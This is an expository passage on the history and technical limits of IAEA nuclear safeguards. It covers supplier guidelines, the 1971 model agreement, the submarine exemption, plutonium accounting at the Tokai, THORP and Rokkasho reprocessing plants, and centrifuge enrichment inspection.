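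Item-specific agreements did not cover plants that a country built for itself, so better terms on imports would not have helped with those plants. Stieff Research and Development Co. points out that India had other plants under safeguards when it tested its device. The agency was inspecting part of India's nuclear industry while another part legally made plutonium for an explosive. India later built a larger reactor, Dhruva, which became the main source of plutonium for its weapons in the 1980s. A perfect agreement on CIRUS would have delayed India, perhaps by many years, but would not have given inspectors access to Dhruva.

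### The suppliers' rules on copied technology

The exporters worked on the first weakness. In July 1974, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States promised to tell the IAEA in advance whenever they exported more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons. Late that year, the Americans and the Soviets agreed to set up a group of exporting countries. About fifteen governments met in London from 1975, and the group, officially called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, soon became known as the London Club. France, which had not joined the NPT, took part on condition that the meetings were private, and this secrecy made importing countries suspicious.

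The group's first guidelines date from September 1977. Under these rules, exporters would:

- require IAEA safeguards on plants that a state without nuclear weapons built with transferred technology;
- exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology and weapon-usable material;
- insist that the importer protect nuclear material against theft;
- require the importer to ask for consent before re-exporting anything.

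The first of these rules was of a new kind, because exporters now wanted safeguards to apply wherever the knowledge was used, as well as to the reactor or fuel they had sold.

The IAEA wrote this idea into three agreements in the mid-1970s, while the London group was still at work. Two covered reprocessing plants that France was selling to South Korea and Pakistan. The third covered a West German sale to Brazil that included eight large power reactors, reprocessing technology, and an enrichment process that separates isotopes by forcing gas through curved jets. Neither Brazil nor Pakistan had joined the NPT.

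If the importer copied the technology in a sensitive plant it had bought, it had to put the copy under safeguards. The same applied if it bought only a blueprint, built a plant from it, and later built another. It was hard to prove that a new plant was a copy, because a government could claim that its own engineers had designed it. The agreements therefore also covered any plant that used "the same or an essentially similar physical or chemical process" within a fixed period after the transfer, which was 20 years in Brazil's case. During that time, the similarity was enough to require safeguards, so the agency did not need to trace where the design came from.

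This cleverly avoided an argument that inspectors would probably have lost. But the importer still had to report the new plant, and the agency had no power to search for an unreported one. Fischer, writing in 1997, calls the concept far-fetched and notes that nobody had tested it. He thinks it would depend on the importer's good faith, or perhaps on intelligence that other governments passed to the agency.

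The clause also could not cover knowledge that carried over to a different process. Brazilian engineers who learned to handle uranium hexafluoride for the German jet process could use that experience with centrifuges, which need the same corrosive gas. Fischer cites reports that this happened in a parallel Brazilian programme, before Brazil gave up its plans for nuclear weapons.

American pressure had more immediate effects than the clauses. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, went to Seoul and Paris to stop the French sales. (Fischer places these missions under President Carter, but Kissinger left office when Carter took over in January 1977.) South Korea cancelled its contract, and France eventually cancelled the one with Pakistan, though Pakistan already had the blueprints. Carter sent envoys to Bonn and Brasília, but they failed to stop the German sale to Brazil. The sale then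 largely collapsed for commercial reasons. The enrichment process was uneconomic, Brazil never used the reprocessing technology, and only one of the eight reactors was still under construction two decades later.

The suppliers' restraint also worked for a time. According to Fischer, authorised exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology stopped completely, although smugglers still got enrichment components to Pakistan and Iraq. Importers objected that the NPT promised its parties the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and that the guidelines treated those parties no better than countries that had refused to sign. Their case was reasonable on the text of the treaty. The suppliers could answer that an enrichment or reprocessing plant brings a country close to having weapon material, whether or not it has signed.

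The guidelines still let a customer keep other plants outside safeguards. The United States went further in its Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which as a general rule allowed nuclear exports to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state had safeguards on all its nuclear material. The act also required Washington to seek new terms in almost all its existing cooperation agreements. This caused much anger, including in Yugoslavia, an NPT member that sent a delegation of ministers and ambassadors to Vienna to complain. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the safeguards condition only after the 1991 Gulf War.

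### The 1971 model agreement

The idea of safeguarding all of a country's nuclear activities was older than the Indian test. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to put all of theirs under safeguards if West Germany did the same. Mexico accepted such an agreement in 1968 under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. The NPT, in force from March 1970, then required such agreements from every party without nuclear weapons.

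The Board set up a committee in April 1970 to work out what these agreements should contain. Forty-eight states took part, and the committee finished in March 1971, eight months after its first proper session began. It produced a model of 116 paragraphs, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

Under the model, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. Uranium from the state's own mines therefore comes under the same rules as imported fuel. If India had signed such an agreement, it would have had to declare both the fuel in CIRUS and the plutonium at Trombay.

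The committee also had to decide which nuclear activities counted as peaceful, since some governments might have argued that enrichment or reprocessing for a military purpose lay outside the agreement. It accepted the IAEA Director General's proposal that processes which only change the chemical or isotopic composition of material are not military in themselves. A state therefore cannot run a complete fuel cycle outside safeguards by calling it military.

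The checks are meant to verify that nobody diverts the material to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". This wording ruled out India's distinction between a bomb and a peaceful explosion. It was also narrower than the older promise not to further any military purpose, and this had consequences for submarines, described below.

| | Item-specific agreement | Comprehensive agreement |
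|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The plants, equipment and material it names, and material produced with them | All nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| Forbidden use | Any military purpose, and explicitly any nuclear explosive in agreements after 1975 | Any nuclear explosive |
| Inspection limit | A number of visits, or access at any time above a threshold | A yearly total of inspector-days |
| Routine access inside a plant | No general restriction to pre-agreed points | Strategic points agreed in advance |

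Every state with a comprehensive agreement must also keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material. The state divides its nuclear industry into *material balance areas*, zones in which it can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock when necessary. It sends the IAEA an initial report on all its material, a report on each month's changes within 30 days after the month ends, and a full balance after every stocktaking. The agency must make full use of this system and avoid duplicating it.

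One of the main disputes was how far the agency should rely on a state's own control system. Japan wanted inspectors to check only that the state was operating its controls. The United States, the Soviet Union and others insisted that the agency make its own measurements, because otherwise a government under suspicion would in effect be certifying itself. Their position prevailed, but the agency must consider the technical quality of the national system when it decides how much to inspect.

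The European members of EURATOM, which had its own inspectors, reopened the question afterwards. Their negotiators had instructions to propose that EURATOM apply the safeguards itself, with the IAEA making only spot checks. The IAEA refused. Under the compromise, both organisations inspect, but EURATOM's inspectors spend more days at each plant. The agreement was signed in April 1973 and came into force in February 1977. The two sides settled the last important details about individual plants only in March 1979.

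Japan obtained similar terms, provided that its national system became as effective and independent as EURATOM's. The IAEA's negotiators justified both arrangements on technical grounds. Fischer, a senior IAEA official at the time, calls this "a convenient fiction". The real reason was that West Germany and Japan would not otherwise have ratified the NPT, and a treaty without them would have been worth much less.

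### What the industrial states got in return

Governments that had agreed to open their whole nuclear industry to inspection wanted limits on what inspectors could do. West Germany, Japan and Italy had already pressed for assurances that the NPT would not hold back their economic development or access to advanced technology. They worried about industrial espionage and about competitors in the United States and Britain, who did not have to admit inspectors.

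Their best-known gain was the rule on *strategic points*, which limits routine inspections to the accounting records and to places that the state and the agency have agreed on in advance. The idea came largely from the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe in West Germany, where Wolf Haefele and Karl Wirtz had studied safeguards as a problem of measuring flows of material. Inspectors do not need to see every machine to account for material, and instruments at a few fixed points can do part of the inspectors' work. A state can also ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially secret process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without learning how the process works.

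Routine inspections are limited to strategic points. By definition, these points must together give the agency all the information it needs "under normal conditions", but this applies only to the plant that the operator has described. An inspector who notices an unexplained building on the way to a strategic point has no routine right to look inside it. The agency can ask for a special inspection if its information is inadequate, but that is a much more serious step. Earlier rules restricted inspectors' access less.

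There are some exceptions. When inspectors check a state's initial report, they can go wherever the report or their inspections indicate nuclear material is present, until the parties have agreed on the strategic points. The agency can also choose some routine inspections at random and make them without notice. For plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the usual notice is 24 hours instead of a week.

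The model agreement also sets a yearly maximum for routine inspection in each state, measured in inspector-days. An inspector-day is one inspector in a plant for up to eight hours. Each reactor or sealed store with more than 5 effective kilograms of material adds 50 inspector-days to the state's maximum. A plant above the same threshold that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, adds at least 450, and more if it is large. Other plants above the threshold add at least 100. Sites with no more than 5 effective kilograms can have one routine inspection a year.

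These numbers make sense if the risk depends on the quantity and form of declared material, but they don't reflect which governments are likely to want a bomb. Fischer observes that the agency inspected Japan, Canada, and West Germany and its neighbours most intensively because the material was there.

### Material, equipment and ore

EURATOM's members also succeeded in limiting the new safeguards to nuclear material. The older item-specific agreements were stronger in that respect because they could also cover equipment. Under a comprehensive agreement, a half-built reactor or a centrifuge in a warehouse is not itself under safeguards. The state must give the agency design information on a new plant as early as possible before nuclear material enters it, and inspectors may check that information on site. But the 1971 text does not require anyone to report how many centrifuges a factory makes.

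Tracking nuclear material but not equipment works as long as the agency knows about all the material, because equipment produces nothing without material, and inspectors who account for all of it will notice when someone uses it in a machine. This approach gives much less protection if a state also has undeclared material, since the machines might have been the easiest thing to notice.

Uranium-exporting countries obtained a related concession at the start of the fuel cycle. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment, so the agency does not inspect mines, mills or stocks of uranium concentrate. The state does not have to report imports and exports of less pure material if it is for a specifically non-nuclear use.

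There were practical reasons not to inspect every mine. Ore is bulky and contains little uranium, so inspecting it all would have required many inspectors for material still far from a weapon. But this left a gap that the older rules also had. The agency could compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, but it had no similar check on concentrate that a country produced and used at home.

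### Countries and material outside the system

Agreements based on the model bind only the governments that sign them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and they still had item-specific agreements at the end of 2006. At India's request, the IAEA negotiated a new one in 2008 to cover India's civilian plants (IAEA, 2008). It was designed so that India could add more plants later, but it did not cover India's military programme. A comprehensive agreement also lasts only as long as the state remains in the NPT. Joining the treaty normally suspends a country's older safeguards agreements without abolishing them, so inspectors might keep some rights over imported plants if the country left.

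Another 31 states had joined the NPT by 2006 but had no safeguards agreement in force. Most had little or no nuclear industry, but the agency could not draw a conclusion about any of them.

The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards. The United States and Britain offered to open their civil plants to inspection anyway, to make the treaty look less unequal and to reassure German and Japanese companies that their American and British competitors would share the burden. The other three later made their own offers.

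The IAEA could not afford to inspect everything on these lists. Maurice Timbs, Australia's governor on the Board, proposed that it choose plants with the most advanced technology or special importance for international trade, and change the selection from time to time. West Germany and other industrial countries supported him and expected the agency to choose a significant share of the plants. The agency has never had the money to inspect more than a few in each country.

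In 2006 the IAEA made about 87 inspections in four of these states and selected no plants in Russia, compared with about 1,950 inspections in states with comprehensive agreements. The voluntary inspections let the agency try out new equipment, and they can save work when material is about to be exported to a country with full safeguards. They do little to help detect a weapons programme, because these states already have weapons and can withdraw material under the terms of their offers.

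The last exception applies to ordinary NPT members. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosives but not other military uses, so a state may fuel a warship with nuclear material. Item-specific agreements are stricter, because their ban on military purposes covers submarines as well as bombs. In the 1950s, the French negotiator Bertrand Goldschmidt mocked that ban by asking whether a nuclear power station could supply electricity to a barracks.

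Paragraph 14 of the model agreement describes how a state can take the material out of safeguards. The state must tell the IAEA about the activity, confirm that it has made no commitment to use the material only peacefully, and promise not to make explosives with it. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

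The agency can settle the timing, procedures and reports, but it cannot approve or reject the military activity and has no right to classified information about it. The text does not define exactly when the exempt activity begins and ends, so a state could try to exempt storage or fuel fabrication as well as the time the fuel spends in the submarine.

No state had completed such an arrangement by September 2021, when Australia, Britain and the United States announced that Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. In March 2023 Australia asked the IAEA to start negotiating one. Australia plans to receive the reactors as sealed units with the fuel already inside, and has said it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme.

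These plans make Australia a relatively easy case. A sealed reactor is closer to an item facility than to a bulk facility, and inspectors could in principle check that each unit arrives and eventually leaves intact, even without seeing its design. But American and British naval reactors use highly enriched uranium, so the material outside routine safeguards would be weapon-usable and could stay there for decades. A country that made its own submarine fuel would be a harder case, because it might claim the exemption for loose powder in a fabrication plant as well as for a sealed core. Whatever scope the IAEA accepts for Australia's exemption is likely to be the starting point for negotiations with such a country.

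## Reprocessing plants in Japan and Britain

Both kinds of safeguards agreement give inspectors unusually extensive access to reprocessing plants. At Tokai, Japan's first reprocessing plant, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of the three daily shifts whenever the plant was running.

Even an inspector who is always in the building cannot see the plutonium, because it is in nitric acid behind thick shielding. Its concentration and chemical form also change many times as it moves through the plant. Inspectors have to rely on instruments and samples, which at first belonged to the operator. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) report in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that the inspectors at West Valley mostly watched the company's staff take measurements and wrote down the readings.

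### Measuring plutonium in solution

Spent fuel arrives as whole assemblies, which inspectors can count and film. Once acid has dissolved the fuel, the plutonium is bulk material.

The operator makes the first accurate measurement of the plutonium in the input accountability tank, by multiplying the volume of solution in each batch by its plutonium concentration. To find the volume, staff blow air through tubes into the liquid and use the pressure to calculate the liquid's depth and density. A laboratory measures the concentration in a sample. Staff measure the plutonium again when it leaves the plant as a purified solution or as oxide powder in cans.

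The Office of Technology Assessment lists the errors that European specialists thought laboratories should be able to achieve in routine work, or would soon have to achieve for the new large plants:

| What staff measure | Method | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium concentration in the input tank | X-ray absorption | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Plutonium concentration in feed and buffer tanks | Mass spectrometry | 0.2–0.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
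| Plutonium concentration in oxide powder | Chemical analysis of a sample | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Total plutonium in oxide powder | Neutron counting | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and partly cancel out, while systematic errors, or biases, push every measurement in the same direction. Suppose a plant processes 400 batches a year with 20 kg of plutonium in each, and the concentration measurements have a random error of 0.4 per cent and a systematic error of 0.2 per cent. The random error is 0.08 kg per batch. It grows with the square root of the number of batches, so over 400 batches it reaches 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 kg. The systematic error is 0.2 per cent of the full 8,000 kg, or 16 kg. Taking more samples reduces only the random error.

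Waste is much harder to measure than product. Some plutonium sticks to the hulls, which are the chopped pieces of metal tube that the acid leaves behind, and some goes into sludge and liquid waste. The specialists' goal for waste tanks was an error of no more than 25 per cent. Waste contains little plutonium, but if 0.5 per cent of 8,000 kg ended up there, an error of 25 per cent would still be 10 kg.

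To estimate the plutonium left in hulls, inspectors use instruments to count neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, then apply the ratio of plutonium to curium in the dissolved fuel. According to Ehinger and Johnson, specialists still debate whether the ratio is the same in the fuel that did not dissolve. At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, the IAEA found that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so nobody was measuring the plutonium in the undissolved particles.

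The last quantity is the plutonium still inside the plant at the end of the accounting period. Staff can measure the plutonium in calibrated tanks, but not in some of the equipment that separates and concentrates it. Operators use models to estimate this part, which the Office of Technology Assessment says might be about 10 per cent of the plutonium in process.

### From 1 per cent to 33 significant quantities

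A large commercial plant processes about 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If the fuel is 1 per cent plutonium, that is about 8,000 kg of plutonium. If the combined error in the annual balance has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the plutonium processed, the standard deviation is about 80 kg.

Even when nothing is missing, material unaccounted for (MUF) varies around zero because of measurement error. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors have to set the alarm level about 1.65 standard deviations above zero, at 132 kg.

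A real loss of 132 kg would trigger this alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss would have to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, for a total of 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. A loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing.

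This calculation assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution of known width, that the operator calculates the material balance once a year, and that inspectors have no other evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment does the same calculation for fuel with 0.8 per cent plutonium and gets 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities. Cutting the error to a fifth would still leave about 5 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg from the 8,000 kg plant by this method, the error in the whole balance must be about 0.03 per cent, several times smaller than the smallest systematic error in the table.

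One per cent is a high but not absurd estimate. A paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, puts the usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput. In 1993, IAEA specialists acknowledged biases of more than 1 per cent in measurements of solutions, ten times the target. But less than 0.3 per cent was unaccounted for in the West Valley trial.

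Small plants largely avoid the problem. The Karlsruhe plant produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year, so with a 1 per cent error, inspectors could have detected a loss of about 10 kg. The Office of Technology Assessment put the limit for conventional accounting at roughly 100 tonnes of fuel a year, about Tokai's capacity.

Until the mid-1980s, the IAEA scaled its detection goal to the size of the plant. Accounting was meant to detect a loss of 8 kg or 3.3 per cent of annual throughput, whichever was larger, which comes to 264 kg for the 8,000 kg plant. The agency's 1991 criteria no longer mention this goal. Removing it was sensible, because a bomb does not take more plutonium when the plant is bigger, but doing so did not improve the measurements.

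### Tokai and the missing 206 kilograms

Tokai began operating in 1977, and the United States organised a series of trials there, called TASTEX, to develop ways of inspecting a plant that runs continuously. The participants tried electronic pressure gauges, which measure volumes much more accurately than the old water gauges, and X-ray methods for measuring plutonium concentration. They also found a way to fix tiny samples on resin beads so that the IAEA could take them to its laboratory.

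Turning these ideas into routine practice took a long time. Researchers had studied near-real-time accounting at Tokai since 1978, but the IAEA started using it there only in 1991. Even then, Ehinger and Johnson report, the operator could not supply reliable figures for its own measurement errors. Without those figures, a statistical test is of little use, because nobody can tell whether a discrepancy is larger than measurement error would normally produce.

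From 1987 the agency spent about ten years working through a 28-item improvement plan. In doing so, it found that its inspectors did not understand the plant's operations well enough. The designers had not treated safeguards as a priority, and much of the equipment added later was unusable or inadequate.

On 28 January 2003, Japan's science ministry announced that plutonium extracted at the Tokai reprocessing plant was 206 kg short of the expected amount (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The plant had extracted about 6,900 kg since 1977. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, began its story with the words "enough plutonium to produce 25 nuclear bombs".

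MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a paper on improving the accounts at Tokai, defines the 206 kg shortfall as a *shipper/receiver difference*, which is the plutonium that power stations calculated was in their spent fuel minus what Tokai measured in the input tank. The discrepancy therefore arose before the plutonium entered the main process, although the press mostly described it as plutonium the plant should have extracted but had not. The power stations' figures were computer estimates, and the ministry's explanations for the difference included errors in those estimates, plutonium left on the hulls, and radioactive decay while the fuel was in storage.

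On 1 April, after the IAEA had checked the corrected accounts, the ministry reduced the figure to 59 kg. It blamed the higher figure on a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

The IAEA said in January that it was still confident nobody had diverted any material. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency expected the corrected amounts to agree with its own independent data, and that in 1996 it had arranged to take random samples of old liquid waste. This makes the official explanation fairly convincing. Still, the original discrepancy averaged about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year over 25 years, and it took until 2003 to correct the accounts. The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, although it averages only about 2.4 kg a year.

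Plutonium also went missing from the accounts at a plant that makes mixed-oxide fuel on the same site, and here the operator knew where it was. In May 1994, Japanese officials admitted that about 70 kg had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) quotes a spokesman for the operator who said they had never expected so much to stick in the production line. (The magazine calls the site a reprocessing plant, but the equipment it describes is a fuel production line.)

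Seventy kilograms is almost nine significant quantities. The inspectors knew that the dust was in the glove boxes, but they also had to know how much was there. If they could measure it only to within 10 per cent, the error would be 7 kg. Cleaning the equipment and weighing what comes out is more reliable, but it interrupts production.

### The critics and THORP

In 1990 the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, published a paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on whether IAEA safeguards at bulk plutonium plants were effective. Miller argued that measurement error sets the limit on what inspectors can detect, and that clever statistics cannot remove it. A later paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*, calls Miller's work seminal and recommends that the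 IAEA improve basic accounting at declared plants before it pursues more streamlined inspections.

The center's earlier paper on timely detection concludes from the size of the errors that a state with a large declared plant could divert a significant quantity undetected within about a month, and a state with a pilot plant could do so within a year.

Its author, Thomas Cochran, also argues that even with better instruments, the alarm could come too late to stop a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within one month, but by its own estimate a state could turn plutonium oxide into weapon components in one to three weeks. Even if inspectors found the loss immediately, the agency would need time to write a report and its Board would need time to take the matter to the UN Security Council. This is a serious criticism of any plan that relies on stopping a bomb after the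 alarm. It is less damaging if safeguards are mainly meant to deter, because the prospect of getting caught may put a government off even if nobody can stop it in time.

IAEA officials replied in the early 1990s that large plants could be safeguarded and that the difficulties had not prevented inspectors from meeting their goals. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because the inspectors' goals are a list of tasks, such as checking specified records, counting specified items and taking specified measurements. An inspector can complete every task at a plant where a loss of several significant quantities would be statistically undetectable. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had Miller on its advisory panel, concluded that the IAEA had not shown it could safeguard a plant as large as the one Japan was building, and had not considered the possibility that it couldn't.

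Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield was a chance to see how far modern design could improve the figures. It could reprocess 1,200 tonnes of fuel a year. EURATOM safeguarded it, and the IAEA had a limited role because Britain already has nuclear weapons. According to a 1987 analysis, the standard deviation of the plant's annual balance would be about 6.7 kg if staff first washed out the plant. Multiplying this by 3.3 gives a detectable loss of 22 kg, or almost three significant quantities.

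That would be a large improvement on 264 kg, but the analysis presented these figures as design targets that the plant might not meet, and they look optimistic. At 0.8 per cent plutonium, 1,200 tonnes of fuel contains 9,600 kg of plutonium. The 6.7 kg figure is only 0.07 per cent of that, while the specialists' targets allowed systematic errors of at least 0.1 per cent in a single type of measurement.

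### Closing the books every few days

Near-real-time accounting replaces the annual balance with a series of balances over shorter periods. Every few days, or even daily, operators estimate how much plutonium is inside the plant, using instruments in the tanks, laboratory results and computer models of the equipment they cannot measure directly.

Suppose the 8,000 kg plant runs for 200 days a year and calculates a material balance every ten days. Each balance covers 400 kg, and a 1 per cent error is 4 kg. If measuring the stock inside the plant adds an error of 2 kg at the start of the period and another 2 kg at the end, the combined error is √(4² + 2² + 2²), or about 4.9 kg. Inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 16 kg within days instead of at the end of the year.

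This works less well for a slow loss, which would be small in every ten-day period. Analysts have to add up the results and look for a trend. The errors in stock mostly cancel out, because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. What matters is whether the remaining errors are random or systematic:

- If they are random, 20 periods give a total error of 4 × √20, or about 18 kg, and inspectors could detect a loss of about 59 kg over the year.
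- If they are systematic, the total error is 4 × 20 = 80 kg, and the detectable loss is 264 kg again.

The method therefore depends on knowing the plant's biases. Inspectors try to learn them during commissioning, when they can be confident that nobody is removing plutonium. Analysts use the MUF values from this period as a baseline and later look for departures from it. A common technique, Page's test, checks whether the running total is drifting faster than random errors would explain, and gives more weight to recent results.

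The IAEA also planned to compare unusually large errors with those at similar plants, because a false baseline would undermine every later check that relied on it. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that very few such plants exist.

Estimates of what the method can achieve at a large plant vary. Some specialists thought inspectors might be able to detect a sudden loss of 8 kg. A German study from 1985 put the detection limits at about 17 kg for a sudden loss and 24 kg for a slow one, and another estimate put the uncertainty at 15 to 30 kg. These figures are much lower than 264 kg, but most are still two to four significant quantities.

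The IAEA's report on TASTEX distinguishes sudden, large losses from slow ones. Inspectors need to detect a sudden, large loss quickly, but they don't need very precise measurements to do it. Detecting a slow loss requires precise measurements, but inspectors have more time to make them, so no single check has to be both fast and very precise.

### Designing Rokkasho for inspectors

In the 1980s, Japan decided to build a plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, with a capacity of 800 tonnes a year. The IAEA had never safeguarded a plant close to this size. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA worked on the problem in a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing). Japan paid for much of it.

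The forum recommended that the operator share its designs early and that inspectors use near-real-time accounting, unattended instruments, cameras and an on-site laboratory. It also suggested that inspectors share some of the operator's instruments to save money and space, as long as they could confirm the data were genuine.

Rokkasho now has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems for safeguards and about 70 camera systems. In the spent fuel area, 12 cameras watch the storage pools from above, six more watch the unloading bays underwater, and radiation detectors show whether a fuel assembly is moving in or out. Other instruments track the level and density of solutions in the tanks, so inspectors can check whether a transfer out of one tank matches the transfer into the next.

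Preparing samples, sending them to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna and evaluating the results could take up to three months, far longer than the one-month goal for separated plutonium. To address this delay, IAEA and Japanese inspectors share an on-site laboratory at Rokkasho. An automatic system there tracks each sample bottle to the tank and back.

The plan also included resident inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment expected Rokkasho to need about 45 inspectors, when the entire IAEA had about 200 inspectors and assistants. Unattended equipment reduces the number needed, but people still have to review the recordings. This takes so long that Ehinger and Johnson want future plants to have fewer cameras.

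They also concede to the critics that measurements at a commercial plant are not sensitive enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity statistically, and write that the IAEA always knew this. The agency therefore added checks that the plant is operating as declared, including short-notice visits, random samples, and analysis of waste for elements whose proportions would change if the operator ran the plant differently.

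The two sides largely agree about measurement but disagree about how much the other checks are worth. These checks make diversion harder because an operator who diverted material would have to keep many separate records consistent. But nobody has calculated the resulting probability of detection, so critics can reasonably object that the IAEA is replacing a weak quantitative measure with an unquantified one.

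Rokkasho also shows how difficult *safeguards by design* is in practice. The term means planning for inspection while engineers are still designing a plant, instead of adding equipment after they have built it. At one time, operators only had to describe a new plant to the IAEA six months before it opened. At Rokkasho the agency began work in 1987, six years before construction started, but this did not prevent several expensive problems:

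- The operator provided design information early, but the IAEA did not yet know what it needed. By the time it did, the operator's contracts made changes very difficult.
- The operator built an exact copy of the input tank for testing. Even so, inspectors discovered during commissioning that air was collecting under metal sleeves around the measuring tubes in the real tank and distorting the readings. Workers had to cut the sleeves away.
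- The automatic sampling system cannot sample many tanks at the same time, so inspectors could not take enough samples for a monthly check. They check the stock about every ten days instead, with fewer samples each time.
- The IAEA started developing its data software too late, and the operator had to change how it reported its data.

Sharing instruments saved less money than LASCAR had hoped. Each party needed proof that the others had not altered the data, and most of the equipment had not been designed to provide it. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own the equipment, and they recommend separate systems for the operator, the state and the IAEA wherever there is room.

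### Rokkasho in 2026

None of this has yet been through a year of full commercial operation. Rokkasho was about 99 per cent built by July 2024, and tests with real spent fuel were about 96 per cent complete, according to Aomori Prefecture (2024). The next month, its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed completion for the 27th time since construction began in 1993. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024) attributes much of the delay to a long review of earthquake safety. Tokai will not reopen, because its operator decided in 2014 to scrap it after Japan tightened its safety rules (The Japan Times, 2018).

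The current deadline for Rokkasho is the end of March 2027. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori said the plant would "definitely be delayed" again, while the national government said the date had not changed, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). On 8 June the company finished explaining its design to the nuclear regulator. It expected to need another three to four months to prepare a revised application, according to METI's progress report *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026).

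Rokkasho would not start producing plutonium immediately after completion, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects none before April 2027. *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that the company plans to extract the first 0.6 tonnes between October 2027 and March 2028, and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year, half the plant's capacity, in the twelve months from April 2030. At that rate, with one annual balance and a 1 per cent error, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 106 kg, or 13 significant quantities.

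## Centrifuge enrichment plants and the Hexapartite Project

Uranium in a centrifuge enrichment plant is easier to account for than plutonium in a reprocessing plant. It stays in one chemical form, uranium hexafluoride, throughout the plant. Only a small amount is inside the centrifuges at any time, and the rest is in large steel cylinders that staff can weigh and inspectors can seal. But checking the cylinders does not show how the operator is using the centrifuges, and until the 1980s inspectors could not enter the centrifuge halls.

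### What a cascade does

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The spinning pushes the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle has slightly more uranium-235. One pipe feeds gas into the machine, and two others carry away the enriched gas and the depleted gas.

A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers connect many into a *cascade*. Machines in series raise the enrichment step by step, and using several machines in parallel at each step lets the plant process more gas. Staff collect the enriched product and the depleted tails in cylinders.

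The same process leads to both reactor fuel and weapon-grade uranium, and reactor fuel is most of the way there. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 4 per cent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the uranium-238 atoms, which leaves 7 atoms of uranium-235 in a total of 175. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. (This ignores the uranium-235 that is lost in the tails.)

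In a mid-1980s account of its safeguards, the IAEA explained that a plant designed for enrichment up to 5 per cent could in principle make weapon-grade uranium. The operator would have to connect more machines in series and fewer in parallel, or put the gas through the cascade repeatedly. Either method would require changes to the piping or to the points where gas enters and leaves. The agency concluded that inspectors could best check for such changes by going into the cascade hall.

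### What inspectors have to detect

In its guide for engineers, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), the IAEA lists three things that inspectors have to detect:

- diversion of declared uranium, whether natural, depleted or low-enriched;
- undeclared production, in which the operator enriches uranium that is not in the records, to the plant's normal level;
- enrichment above the declared maximum, especially the production of highly enriched uranium.

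Highly enriched uranium is the greatest concern. Low-enriched uranium also needs watching because a state could quickly enrich it further, perhaps in a secret plant, or use it to fuel a reactor that makes plutonium, according to Boyer, Anheier and colleagues (2013) in *Incorporation of New, Automated Environmental Sampling Systems into Safeguards Approaches*, a report from four US national laboratories.

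Material accountancy deals mainly with diversion. Inspectors weigh cylinders, measure enrichment from the gamma rays that pass through the steel, and send samples to a laboratory. They then check separate balances for total uranium and uranium-235.

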